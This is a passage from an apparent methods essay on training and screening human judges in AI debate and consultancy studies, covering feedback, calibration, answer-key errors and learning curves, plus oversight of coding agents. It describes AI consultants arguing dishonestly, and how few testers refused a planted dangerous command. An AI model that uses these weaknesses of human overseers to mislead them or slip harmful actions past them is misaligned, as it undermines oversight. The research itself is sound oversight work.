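| 12 items | 8 | 19% | 16% |
| 12 items | 9 | 7% | 35% |
| 12 items | 10 | 2% | 61% |
| 12 items, with one retake on new items | 9 | 14% | 12% |
| 24 items | 16 | 8% | 12% |

Whether a strict rule is worthwhile depends on how many recruits are guessing. If 3 of 30 recruits guess and the other 27 have 75% accuracy, the 9-of-12 rule removes nearly all the guessers, but also about nine or ten good judges. The group's average accuracy rises only from 72.5% to just under 75%, and a third of the good judges are lost. A researcher with few recruits may do better to give more practice to those who fail.

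A single pass mark can also admit people who believe every consultant. If such a person is right in 90% of debates, they have a 53% chance of getting all six debates right and therefore passing. The researchers could add a rule that judges must reject at least one of the three dishonest consultants. This would exclude anyone who believes all three, while a judge with 75% accuracy would fail the requirement less than 2% of the time.

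A pass mark also inflates the average practice score of the judges who pass. Judges with a true accuracy of 75% who pass will average 82% on the practice set, because lucky judges are more likely to pass. When their average falls to 75% on the test, the test may seem harder or the judges tired, even though their true accuracy hasn't changed.

Khan and colleagues screened recruits on how often they agreed with the consensus and on the quality of their written explanations, rather than setting a pass mark for correct answers. After the training week, recruits spent a second week on 24 hard science-fiction questions without seeing the answers. The researchers rated each person's explanations high, medium or low, then removed everyone with a low rating and the bottom quarter on agreement, which left 21 people. The bottom quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so agreement could account for most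 of the nine removals.

The researchers did not select judges by their accuracy on hard questions, so they couldn't inflate the judges' accuracy in the main result by dropping people who got those questions wrong.

The cost is that agreement can reward shared mistakes. Suppose the consensus is right on a share *c* of two-answer questions, and a judge with accuracy *a* makes errors unrelated to everyone else's. The judge agrees with the consensus at a rate of

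$$ac + (1-a)(1-c).$$

Filtering judges by their agreement with the consensus favours the more accurate ones when the consensus is usually right. If it is right 90% of the time, a judge with 80% accuracy agrees with it 74% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy agrees 58% of the time. If the consensus is right only 40% of the time, those rates become 44% and 48%, so the filter favours the less accurate judge. When Khan and colleagues checked accuracy afterwards, the workers ranked in much the same order as they had by agreement. This is good evidence that the filter worked for their questions, which people usually answered correctly, but it doesn't show that the filter would work for questions that most people get wrong.

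Agreement in this study also depended partly on chance, because the platform generated a new transcript for each judge and randomized the consultant's side. Two judges could disagree because one had an honest consultant and the other a dishonest one. The ratings of explanations are also flawed because they were based on writing quality, and some good judges write poorly.

Rahman and colleagues relied much more on selection than on training. They surveyed 650 people and shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent answers and for demographic balance. They then cut the group to 68 by checking completion time and thoroughness, leaving half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Judges read a page of guidelines before discussing a claim with the AI, but the paper describes no practice items or comprehension check. The data therefore include first consultancy sessions, when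 judges were still learning the interface.

The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debate phase, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, but the debate judges had been selected and had more experience. Judges' accuracy before they saw any arguments was similar in the two phases, at 63.2% and 61.4%, so the selection hadn't simply kept people who knew more about COVID-19. But that comparison doesn't measure skill at weighing arguments, which is closer to what the researchers had selected for. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

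People who drop out can distort a comparison in the same way. If half the recruits must pass training and the other half get none, the trained group will do better even if the training is useless, because it has lost its weakest members. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the test items, including any willing recruits who failed or dropped out of training, and analyzing people in the groups they started in. Otherwise, they should at least report how many people started and finished each stage.

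### Freezing the instructions

Researchers should settle the instructions, examples, practice items and pass rule before anyone judges a test item. Khan and colleagues changed the score display and added the calibration game between the filtering week and the main experiments, so all the main results came after both changes.

Suppose researchers add a warning about misleading quotations on the tenth day of a study, and accuracy rises by eight points. If all the judges started on the same day, they were also more practiced by then, so researchers can't tell whether the warning or the practice raised accuracy. If the judges started on different days, the effect of the warning should appear on the same date for everyone, while the effect of practice should depend on how many items each judge has completed. Staggered starts are therefore useful even when researchers plan no changes.

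Some changes to the instructions never appear in the written version. A researcher who answers one judge's question by email has given that judge different instructions from everyone else. The tips about GPT-4 that Michael and colleagues' participants traded in feedback sessions were also part of their training. The simplest remedy is to log such answers and send them to every judge at the same time. If a mistake in the instructions is too serious to leave, the researchers should correct it and record which version applied to each judgment. They can treat the earlier judgments as practice, as long as they decide to do so before looking at the results. They should also choose the pass mark before looking at the results, because comparing the results at 8, 9 and 10 out of 12 gives them three chances to find a difference between protocols.

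## Revealing correct answers after judgments

Outcome feedback means telling a judge, after a judgment, which answer was correct. This may teach judges even when researchers have frozen the written instructions, because a judge can change their approach before the next item. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback throughout their study, while Khan and colleagues stopped it before the test began.

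### Feedback throughout, or only in training

In Michael and colleagues' study, the platform showed everyone the correct answer as soon as the judge ended a session. Judges then filled in a form about why they had been right or wrong and how sound their reasoning looked in retrospect. The debaters, who had read the story, also rated the judge's reasoning. Three leaderboards ranked people by their average scores as judges, as defenders of right answers and as defenders of wrong ones. Everyone earned the same hourly wage.

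The group also met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong and share tips, but discussed only stories that every participant had finished. By the time these meetings became regular, participants knew human debate well but were still getting used to consultancy and AI debaters, so most of the coaching was about the newer protocols.

Khan and colleagues revealed answers only during the practice week. They withheld answers for the rest of the project, including the four-week test, to reduce learning effects.

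The two accuracy figures therefore measure different things. Michael and colleagues' 84% is the accuracy of judges who were told the correct answer after every debate. It is averaged over months in which they may still have been improving, so it doesn't measure their accuracy at either the start or the end. Khan and colleagues' 88% is the accuracy of judges who learned from easy questions with known answers and then judged hard ones without feedback, which is closer to a real overseer's position. On the hard questions, these judges could still get used to the transcripts and the debaters' style, but they had no direct way to find out which of their habits worked.

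Comparing 88% with 84% does not show that withholding answers is harmless, because Khan and colleagues also used AI debaters, screened their judges, filtered the questions more strictly and fixed the number of rounds. Any of these differences could have shifted the result by four points in either direction.

Debate beat consultancy by ten points in both studies, but this is only weak evidence that feedback doesn't affect the comparison between protocols. With 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, the true gap in Michael and colleagues' study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to twenty points.

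To find out whether revealing correct answers trains better judges, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one pool to receive answers or not, then test everyone on new stories without feedback. If feedback raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, they would need about 900 independent test judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

### What one correct answer can teach

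Two sessions that Michael and colleagues published show how little a judge may learn from a verdict of "Correct!" or "Incorrect!". In a debate about the story "The Avenger", the judge stopped after one round with 70% on the wrong answer. In a consultancy about "The Cool War", the judge ended a much longer session with only 60% on the wrong answer. The platform displayed "Incorrect!" to both, although the first judge had made an avoidable mistake and the second had good reason to be unsure and said so.

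The third session was about the specialties of two doctors in a story called "Rx". The correct answer was medicine and surgery, but the judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The judge admitted being deeply confused, put 60% on "Unknown", and then saw the message "Correct!".

Even when the answer key is right, a sound judgment can turn out wrong by chance. Suppose a judge is choosing between two habits, one that gives the right answer 80% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. If she tries each on ten items, the better habit will score no higher than the worse one about 22% of the time. Real judges never compare habits this cleanly, because they use several at once, on questions of varying difficulty, and may remember a painful mistake better than a run of successes.

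Cognitive feedback gives a judge more information than the correct answer alone, because it describes how the judgment relates to the evidence. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, describes a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor that divided cognitive feedback into three parts. Task information covers how the available cues relate to the right answer, cognitive information covers how the person uses those cues, and functional validity information covers how the person's judgments relate to the task, such as how closely they track the right answers.

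Task information might show a debate judge that the debater with more verified quotations was right in 55% of the practice items. Cognitive information might show that the judge sided with that debater 90% of the time. From the two figures, the judge can see that they should rely less on the number of quotations, which they might never learn from a list of right and wrong answers.

The 1989 review singled out task information as affecting performance. In an oversight study, this is also the riskiest kind of feedback to give, because a cue may predict the right answer only in that set of questions. Researchers can safely tell judges that a quotation may be accurate but irrelevant, but telling them that the longer answer is usually correct would teach them an artifact of the question set.

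Feedback on judges' reasoning is a less risky alternative. Someone who has read the story could tell the judge that a verdict was wrong but well reasoned, or right for a bad reason. The ratings that Michael and colleagues collected from debaters could serve this purpose, although a debater who has just lost may not assess the judge fairly. A neutral reader would be better but would add to the cost.

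Feedback of any kind can also do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from 23,663 observations across many kinds of task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put the average person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. The paper also found that feedback became less effective as it drew attention away from the task and towards the self. A leaderboard may shift judges' attention in this way, since it shows them how they compare with colleagues but not what they missed. This is an inference from other tasks, and the effect could be different for competitive debaters, who are used to being ranked.

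### Scores and calibration

Judges can learn from a score, but not from a verdict, whether they were too confident. Under Michael and colleagues' rule, judges scored $\log_2(p)$ minus 0.05 per extra round, where *p* is the probability they gave to the correct answer. While judges were deciding, a chart showed the score they would get if either answer proved correct.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time but always reports 95% confidence. Before the charge for extra rounds, her average score is

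$$0.8\log_2(0.95) + 0.2\log_2(0.05) \approx -0.92.$$

If she gives the same answers but reports 80%, it is

$$0.8\log_2(0.80) + 0.2\log_2(0.20) \approx -0.72.$$

Her overconfidence costs her 0.20 points per judgment, as much as four extra rounds. More generally, if her true chance of being right is *q* and she reports *p*, she loses an average of

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

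This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. Michael and colleagues use it to prove that judges get the best expected score by reporting honestly. The penalty for extra rounds doesn't affect the proof, because it is already fixed when judges submit their final probability.

The judge may not notice this from her individual scores. When she is right, reporting 95% earns −0.07 and reporting 80% earns −0.32, so exaggeration looks slightly better four times out of five. When she is wrong, reporting 95% earns −4.32 instead of −2.32. Over ten judgments, there is a 38% chance that exaggerating scores higher than honesty. A judge who mainly wants to top a leaderboard might take that gamble, even though the rule rewards honesty on average.

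Judges in the study stayed overconfident in their most confident judgments, despite seeing the chart, their scores and the correct answer after every session. In human debates, they were right in 88% of the judgments they made with at least 95% confidence. Their average score was −0.89. If they had always reported 84% confidence in the answer they favoured, they would have averaged about −0.77, even with a penalty for all 2.7 rounds of the average debate. They couldn't have known the 84% figure at the start, but a summary of their own results would have given them a rough estimate.

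A summary needs many judgments, though. If a judge is right 80% of the time at a given confidence level, 20 judgments at that level measure her accuracy only to within about 18 percentage points, while 200 measure it to within about 6. The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' study judged an average of about 22 sessions each, spread over all confidence levels and four combinations of protocol and expert.

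In the classic experiments reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people assigned probabilities to their answers on general-knowledge tests. In the first experiment, participants completed 11 sessions of 200 assessments and received detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. They learned a lot, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

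Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest why one round could be enough. People first form a feeling of certainty and then turn it into a number. If the feeling tracks accuracy fairly well and the mistake lies in the conversion, they may only need to learn to say 80% where they have been saying 95%. The overconfident judge above gains 0.20 points per item from this correction without changing any answers.

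She hasn't become any better at telling which debates she has misjudged. This ability is called discrimination, and in a study using slides of artworks, Stone and Opel (2000) treated it as a training target distinct from calibration. Suppose our judge is right 95% of the time on half the items and 65% on the other half. If she can tell the halves apart and reports those figures, her average score rises from −0.72 to −0.61. Researchers who report only the score can't tell whether feedback taught judges to turn their feelings of confidence into more accurate probabilities or to recognize the hard cases.

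Calibration training also transferred poorly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that practice on general-knowledge questions, such as the calibration game that Khan and colleagues used, will calibrate people who read debates. Calculating the feedback from judgments of practice transcripts would be safer.

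Benson and Önkal compared several kinds of feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992). People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Calibration feedback improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. This suggests that feedback on batches much smaller than 200 can help, at least when errors are large. In the Good Judgment Project, both practice and the brief training were associated with better accuracy. But that training combined several lessons, so its success doesn't show how much judges would gain from calibration feedback alone.

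There is also a theoretical reason to be careful about blaming judges for poor calibration when they never learn the answers. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who know all earlier outcomes should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect it only if they regard the items as independent.

Suppose a judge working with a new AI consultant thinks she is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50%. She can reasonably report 70% confidence on every item, yet by the end she will look either underconfident or overconfident. If researchers reveal the answers and she gets the first five right, she can reasonably raise her estimate to 88%. Some of the miscalibration in a study without feedback may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the AI, and good calibration in a study with feedback may not last when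 the AI changes. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people in calibration might be misplaced.

### How revealed answers leak

A revealed answer can also help judges with later items without improving their skill, most simply when a second question is about the same story. A judge who has learned that Pashkov used the Cubans as scapegoats in "The Cool War" already knows part of the plot when asked who left the invoice in the car. Michael and colleagues prevented this with a limit of one question per story. Khan and colleagues never reused a story in their human experiments, which left them only 200 usable questions for the whole project.

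Judges can also tell one another the answers. Michael and colleagues sometimes ran several debates on the same question, and many of the participants knew each other from the university debate team. They delayed group reviews until everyone had finished a story, which prevented the most obvious leaks but couldn't stop private conversations. In Khan and colleagues' test, all 21 judges worked through the same 47 questions in different orders. If the platform had revealed the answers, the first judge to reach a question could have told the other 20. Researchers can check for such leaks by testing whether, among judges with equal experience, accuracy on a question rises after its answer first becomes available.

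Revealing answers also makes it easier for judges to exploit a fixed balance of honest and dishonest consultants, because they can count exactly how many of each remain. With six of each, a judge who always guesses the type with more remaining can expect to get 64% right without reading any arguments, and she will know the last answer for certain. Randomizing each consultant's side independently removes this advantage.

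Feedback can also teach judges to use clues that have nothing to do with the arguments. Michael and colleagues noticed that debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the platform hid both speeches until both were ready. A judge might notice such a delay without knowing what it meant, but could soon work it out if shown the correct answer after every debate. Judges could also learn question writers' habits this way. Before reading any argument about a story called "Muck Man", one judge leaned slightly towards an answer because it seemed too clever to be an invented distractor. That answer was correct, and revealing it would encourage the judge to guess that way again.

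Each way of timing feedback allows different leaks.

| When judges learn the answers | What feedback can teach | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing directly; judges learn only from the work itself | Nothing from the answer key, though transcripts about the same story can still overlap |
| During practice only | How to avoid basic mistakes before the test | Regularities that practice and test items share, such as the same writers or AI model |
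| After everyone finishes a batch | What went wrong in particular cases, if judges can still remember or reread them | Facts about stories that return later, and the remaining balance if researchers fixed it across batches |
| As totals for a batch | Calibration, or a tendency to trust consultants too much | Individual answers if the batch is tiny or the score is perfect, and the remaining balance if totals list honest and dishonest consultants separately |
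| After every item | What went wrong while the case is fresh | All of the above, plus answers that judges pass on to people still working |

Reporting only total scores suits calibration training because judges don't need to know which items they got wrong. But if a judge learns that she got five out of five right, she knows all five answers, so batches should be large. Delayed feedback explains mistakes better if judges can reread the transcript. They may need to reread it even when feedback is immediate, because debates can stretch over days. In the third round of the debate about "The Cool War", the judge apologized for a misreading from the week before.

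If researchers want to know how people perform when nobody can correct them, they should reveal answers during practice, give each judge a calibration summary, and then give no further feedback. If they want to know how good judges can become, they can reveal answers after every item, as long as they use a new story each time and randomize sides independently. They can then withhold answers for a final set of items to check whether accuracy holds up.

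### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that the revealed answer is correct. In Michael and colleagues' study, debaters who had read the story rated the official answer as fully disputable in 10% of cases and leaned towards calling it wrong in another 3%. The researchers estimated from these ratings that even a judge who knew the whole story would match the official answer only about 92.5% of the time. Among the human debates that judges got wrong, 13% had a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong official answer. In those cases, the "Incorrect!" verdict may have discouraged judges from sound reasoning.

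A wrong answer key adds some error to the accuracy figure, and it does more damage if researchers reveal it to judges, who then learn to predict the question writer's mistakes. Predicting those mistakes is useful in this study because the writer's answer decides the score. The "Rx" debate had already turned into an argument about what the writer might have been thinking. One debater said in the opening speech that neither answer was correct, then looked for reasons why someone might have written "Blood, Brain".

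Researchers should have people with access to the full story check the answer key before any judge sees it. They can remove disputed questions, or keep them for scoring but show the judge "disputed" in place of a verdict. If they find a problem only after the study starts, they should tell every judge who received the faulty feedback.

The check needs to cover every question, not just those judges got wrong. Otherwise, researchers will remove bad questions that counted against judges and keep those that counted in their favour, which inflates accuracy. If Michael and colleagues had reviewed only the errors, they would have missed the "Rx" debate, because the official answer matched the judge's guess.

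## Measuring improvement over many sessions

Nora judged 13 of her first 20 debates correctly and 17 of her last 20. A judge with a constant 75% chance of being right would show at least that much improvement about one time in ten. One judge's record is therefore rarely enough to show whether she learned anything. Researchers need a learning curve for a whole group, which plots performance against the number of items each person has already judged.

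### What to plot

Accuracy is the obvious measure of improvement, but it can also rise because the later questions are easier. The simplest safeguard is to give every judge the same questions in a different random order, so that each question comes early for some judges and late for others. The AI model, its prompts and the instructions also have to stay the same, because clearer arguments from an AI debater can raise accuracy even if the judges haven't improved.

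A plot of judges' improvement should have the number of items each judge has already completed on the horizontal axis, not the number of days, because on the same day one judge may be on a fifth debate and another on a fiftieth.

Studies should plot calibration separately from accuracy. If judges are right 80% of the time throughout, but their average confidence drops from 92% to 81%, they have learned something useful that the accuracy curve doesn't show.

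Time and rounds are harder to interpret. A judge who used to ask for four rounds and now asks for two may be finding the decisive evidence sooner, or may have stopped looking for it. Michael and colleagues report a measure that helps here, the information a judge gains per round. For one session it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\log_2\frac{p_T}{p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer before any arguments, $p_T$ is the final probability, and *T* is the number of rounds. A judge who goes from 50% to 80% on the correct answer in four rounds gains 0.17 bits per round, and 0.34 if she gets there in two. If she hurries and ends up with 80% on the wrong answer after two rounds, she loses 0.66 bits per round. The study's averages were 0.09 bits for human debates and 0.01 for human consultancies. Plotted against experience, this measure would rise for judges who became more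 efficient and fall for those who became careless.

### What the debate studies offer

No one seems to have published a plot of judges' accuracy against their experience for debate or consultancy. Carro and colleagues couldn't have produced one, since each of their participants judged only one debate. Michael and colleagues had people judge for months, but their paper doesn't include such a plot.

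An analyst could draw a rough learning curve from the released sessions. If the analyst split the 154 human debates into each judge's earlier and later halves, with 77 debates in each, they could estimate the change in accuracy only to within about 12 percentage points either way.

Adding the other sessions would give the analyst more data but would make it harder to separate the effects of date, protocol and the judge's experience, because consultancies began only in June and AI debates in July. If judges spent the spring on debates and split the summer evenly between debates and consultancies, their monthly accuracy would fall from 84% to 79% even if their accuracy on each protocol stayed the same. Participants also joined and left between spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others, so the early and late sessions came from somewhat different groups of people.

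The same problem affects the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy, though it isn't clear whether it widens or narrows the gap. Judging earlier debates should have helped the judges weigh arguments in consultancy too, but they were new to questioning a lone consultant. The team's statistical model accounts for differences in skill between judges, both overall and in particular settings, but it treats each judge's skill as fixed from February to August. An analyst could reduce the problem a little by comparing the consultancies only with human debates that the same judges completed after June.

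That model also suggests that judges differed from one another far more in AI consultancy than in any other setting. Some may have learned GPT-4's habits sooner than others, but 76 AI consultancies are too few to distinguish quick learners from judges who were good at the task from the start.

Khan and colleagues come closer to measuring a learning curve because they ran seven experiments before their main test. Accuracy with finished debate transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% in those experiments and was 88% in the main test. This is only weak evidence that judges learned little after their initial training, because the team changed the questions, prompts and models each time. Judges could have improved while the questions got harder, or become less careful while the debaters got better.

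Judges may also have had little room to improve. People who could read the whole story answered 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly. Khan and colleagues kept only the less ambiguous of these questions, so they expected readers of the full text to score somewhat higher than 89%. Judges who saw only quotations were already close to that level.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If a quarter of the 2,362 judgments in the seven experiments were of finished debates, each experiment had about 84 such judgments. Even if true accuracy were identical in all seven, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would typically differ by about nine percentage points, and the observed difference was six. Even with constant questions and models, an estimate of the change from the first experiment to the last would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

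The main test is better suited to measuring a learning curve than the earlier experiments, because every judge answered the same questions under fixed instructions. If the question order was random for each judge, comparing the first and second halves of each judge's work would measure the change in accuracy to within about five percentage points. But it would miss whatever the judges learned from their first items, because they had already judged many before the main test.

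### Spotting machine-written text

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of practice over many more rounds in a simpler task. Students played a guessing game with ten-sentence passages that all began with human writing. About nine in ten passages switched at some point to text from a language model. Players saw one sentence at a time and had to say when the switch had happened. They earned five points for an exact guess, one point less for every sentence they were late, and nothing if they guessed too early. The game then revealed who had written each sentence, so players got outcome feedback after every round.

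The players came from two sections of a university course on AI. Students in the first section got basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for 30 minutes of play. Those in the second got a detailed guide to the errors that language models make, and their credit depended on their score. In the second section, scores rose with the number of rounds played (a correlation of 0.42), but in the first they didn't (−0.06).

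Feedback after every round evidently wasn't enough for the students with basic instructions to improve, though half an hour may also have been too short. One section got both the guide and the credit, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. In an exit survey, having read the guide predicted a player's average score better than any other answer, but conscientious students may be both more likely to read a guide and better at the game. The correlation between practice and scores shows how consistently scores rose, not how much.

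After 50 rounds in an assigned genre, players could choose what to read, and recipes were the most popular choice. Recipes were easier than news or stories because a player could check each step against the list of ingredients. Someone who switched to recipes after round 50 would probably have scored higher without getting any better.

The credit rule could have distorted the curve in the opposite direction. Students earned the maximum credit at 500 points. A player who averaged 3 points per round would reach that total in 167 rounds, while one with the overall average of 2.08 would need about 240. If students stopped once they had full credit, the best players would have left first, which would have lowered the later part of the curve.

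Players got faster with practice, even though they tended to score higher on rounds that took them longer. A study that measured skill by speed would therefore have recorded an improvement that might partly have been haste. Some students also found they could earn points without effort by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers had to filter out their rounds.

The game shows that people can get better at a detection task when they have guidance and a reason to try. It is much weaker evidence about judging arguments, because nobody was trying to persuade the players. Most of the machine text came from versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and players could learn its typical mistakes, such as adding cream when the ingredients included none. Practice may help less when a model makes fewer such mistakes. Dugan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which evaluators trained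 to recognize text from the more capable GPT-3 levelled off at about 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Supervising coding agents

Much longer curves exist for people who use AI agents at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a tool in which the company's AI model writes and runs code for a user. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the model at any time.

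People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble.

That is plausible, but neither figure measures whether users made the right decisions. Someone who interrupts more often may be catching more errors or may just be less patient. When Anthropic had its model classify interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the model was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users had received enough help to carry on alone.

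Users who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 took about five sessions a day, including weekends. People who use the tool that much may have trusted it more from the beginning. To separate this from learning, researchers would have to compare heavy users' late sessions with their own first 50.

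Researchers can plant errors to measure whether users catch them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers did worse late in long sessions, but the study can't show whether people improve from one session to the next, because each tester saw only one planted command. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic published the result as part of its case for replacing manual approval with an automated check.

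Unlike approval rates, the planted commands show whether users catch dangerous requests. Real users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, which isn't necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in a hundred were dangerous. If users' approval rate rose from 95% to 97% with experience, they might have become careless or learned to stop refusing harmless commands. An oversight study could plant an error every few sessions and plot how many each group of judges caught and how many sound actions they wrongly refused.

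A third set of figures mostly compares different people, so it isn't a learning curve. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an AI model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verifiable success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. This resembles the early jump and plateau that many people expect from practice, but the sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. The ratings also depended partly on whether the user corrected the model or the model corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

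### Reading the shape of a curve

Practice often brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Judges have a reason to follow this pattern, since they can learn the rules of a protocol in a few items, and then have only the harder parts of the job left to learn. A simple model of such a curve is

$$A_n = A_\infty - (A_\infty - A_0)e^{-kn},$$

where $A_0$ is accuracy at the start, $A_\infty$ is the level at which it settles, *n* is the number of items judged so far, and *k* sets the speed of learning. On this exponential curve, a judge closes the same fraction of the remaining gap with every item. Psychologists long favoured a power curve instead, on which that fraction shrinks with practice, so improvement trails off more slowly and never quite seems to stop.

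The choice between a power curve and an exponential curve affects how much training looks worthwhile, and averaging across learners can lead researchers to the wrong one. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) found that individual learners followed exponential curves. According to *Refining the Law of Practice*, the power curve was an artifact of averaging. The paper also proposes a curve that allows for a slow start, and a delayed exponential curve did best in a clear majority of the tasks it examined. This work all concerns response speed, so applying it to judges' accuracy is an inference.

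Suppose that all judges start at 60% accuracy and eventually settle at 90%. Half of them close half the remaining gap every 5 items, and the other half take 40 items to do so. After 20 items, the fast judges are at 88% and have almost nothing left to gain, while the slow ones are at only 69%. The group's average is 74% after 10 items, 82% after 40 and 86% after 80, which could be mistaken for a group in which everyone learned quickly and then kept improving slowly. If the researchers choose a single length of training from the average, they will waste the fast judges' time or stop the slow ones too early.

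Averages can also hide sudden changes. Suppose ten judges each jump from 60% to 90% accuracy when they realize they can ask a debater for the rest of a quotation. If the first judge realizes this after 4 items, the second after 8, and so on, the average climbs steadily over 40 items, although no judge ever had an accuracy of 75%. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* discusses practice data from four tasks in which the group curves were smooth but the individual data looked considerably different. It warns that researchers need very many observations per person to identify a jump. Debate studies rarely have that many, but researchers can look for a jump in what judges do, such as the first time each one asks for a longer quotation.

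Dropout can raise judges' average accuracy over time even if nobody learns. If a study starts with 30 judges who never improve, half with 65% accuracy and half with 85%, their average is 75%. If ten of the weaker judges quit after 20 items, the average for the remaining 20 is 80%.

Researchers can remove this effect by plotting only people who finished every item, but that can cause the opposite error and understate improvement. Some judges quit because they had an unlucky start and saw a poor score. The judges who remain are then more likely to have had a lucky start, which makes their early accuracy too high. It is safer to pay for completion, withhold scores from judges until the end, and report how many judges were still working at each point on the curve.

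### Isolating learning with a fresh group

Random order, fixed models and low dropout make a learning curve easier to trust, but researchers can rarely keep everything constant for months. Adding a group of judges who start later lets them measure the effect of practice directly.

The researchers recruit all the judges from one pool and randomly assign them to an early group or a fresh group. They divide the questions into, say, four blocks of 15. They use pilot results to make the blocks equally difficult and give each block the same balance of honest and dishonest consultants. The early group goes through onboarding and then judges all four blocks, with the questions in random order within each block. The fresh group goes through the same onboarding just before the fourth block and judges only that block, in the same week as the early group and with the same model.

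Let $V_1$ and $V_4$ be the early group's accuracy on the first and fourth blocks, and $F_4$ the fresh group's accuracy on the fourth. The early group's total change is

$$V_4 - V_1 = (V_4 - F_4) + (F_4 - V_1).$$

The first bracket is the effect of having judged the earlier blocks. The second is the effect of everything else that changed, such as easier questions, a revised prompt or an update to the model. A curve for the early group alone shows only the sum of the two, so it can be badly misleading about how much judges learned.

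| Early group, first block | Early group, fourth block | Fresh group, fourth block | What the figures suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 84% | 72% | Practice explains the whole rise |
| 72% | 84% | 78% | Practice explains six points, and easier conditions explain the other six |
| 72% | 84% | 84% | Practice made no difference, and conditions became easier |
| 72% | 72% | 62% | Practice added ten points, but harder conditions hid the gain |

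Khan and colleagues' results stayed flat across their series of experiments, which could fit either the last row or a row in which nothing changed. The results can't distinguish the two because the later experiments included no new judges.

Comparing early judges with fresh ones works only if the two groups still contain similar people by the fourth block. Judges who find the work dull or difficult will drop out of the early group over several weeks, while the fresh group has had no similar period in which to quit. Researchers can offer early judges who quit extra pay to come back for the fourth block. They can also give the fresh group unrelated paid work, such as proofreading, during the waiting weeks, so that unreliable people have the same chance to leave.

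Researchers should not tell either group the correct answers during the fourth block. Even without feedback, the fresh judges will get used to the task, so the comparison slightly understates the effect of practice. If most learning happens in the first few items, however, the understatement could be large, and researchers should report the first five items of the block separately.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 85%, such a study needs about 250 independent judgments per group, or about 670 for the six-point effect in the table's second row. Fifteen judgments from one person provide less information than fifteen from different people, because a judge who does well on some items tends to do well on others. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between one judge's results, detecting the ten-point effect takes about 29 judges per group instead of 17, at 15 judgments each.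 Researchers who want a full curve can start further fresh groups at the second and third blocks. If they can add only one group, it should start at the second block, since judges probably learn most from their first few items.

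## Separating oversight skill from knowledge of the test

A comparison with fresh judges can show how much practice raised accuracy, but not what the practiced judges learned. Some or all of the gain may come from artifacts of the study that would be useless in real oversight. Judges can pick these up from how people wrote the questions, how researchers selected them, the study's procedure, or the habits of one AI model. Researchers can remove many artifacts before a study starts. To find out whether judges have learned any that remain, researchers have to test the judges where those artifacts no longer help.

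### Clues in the questions

People who write wrong answers probably have habits, just as the question writers in Parmar and colleagues' study did. One writer may make wrong answers more specific than right ones, and another may fill them with words from the story to make them tempting. A judge who notices such a pattern can reject the wrong answer without following the debate.

Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had to work out what each question's writer had in mind. The researchers point out that this would change if people used debate to answer their own questions. When a real question is ambiguous, the right reading depends on who is asking and why, so being good at guessing what a quiz writer meant would help a judge little.

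Researchers can use questions from several writers and save those of one or two writers for the final test. They can also write two questions for the same pair of answers, so that each answer is correct once. For the story "The Cool War", one question could ask why Pashkov sold the arms (to use the Cubans as scapegoats), and the other could ask what motive he gave the Cubans (to cause trouble for the Americans). If half the judges get each question, they can't tell which answer is right from the wording of the answers alone.

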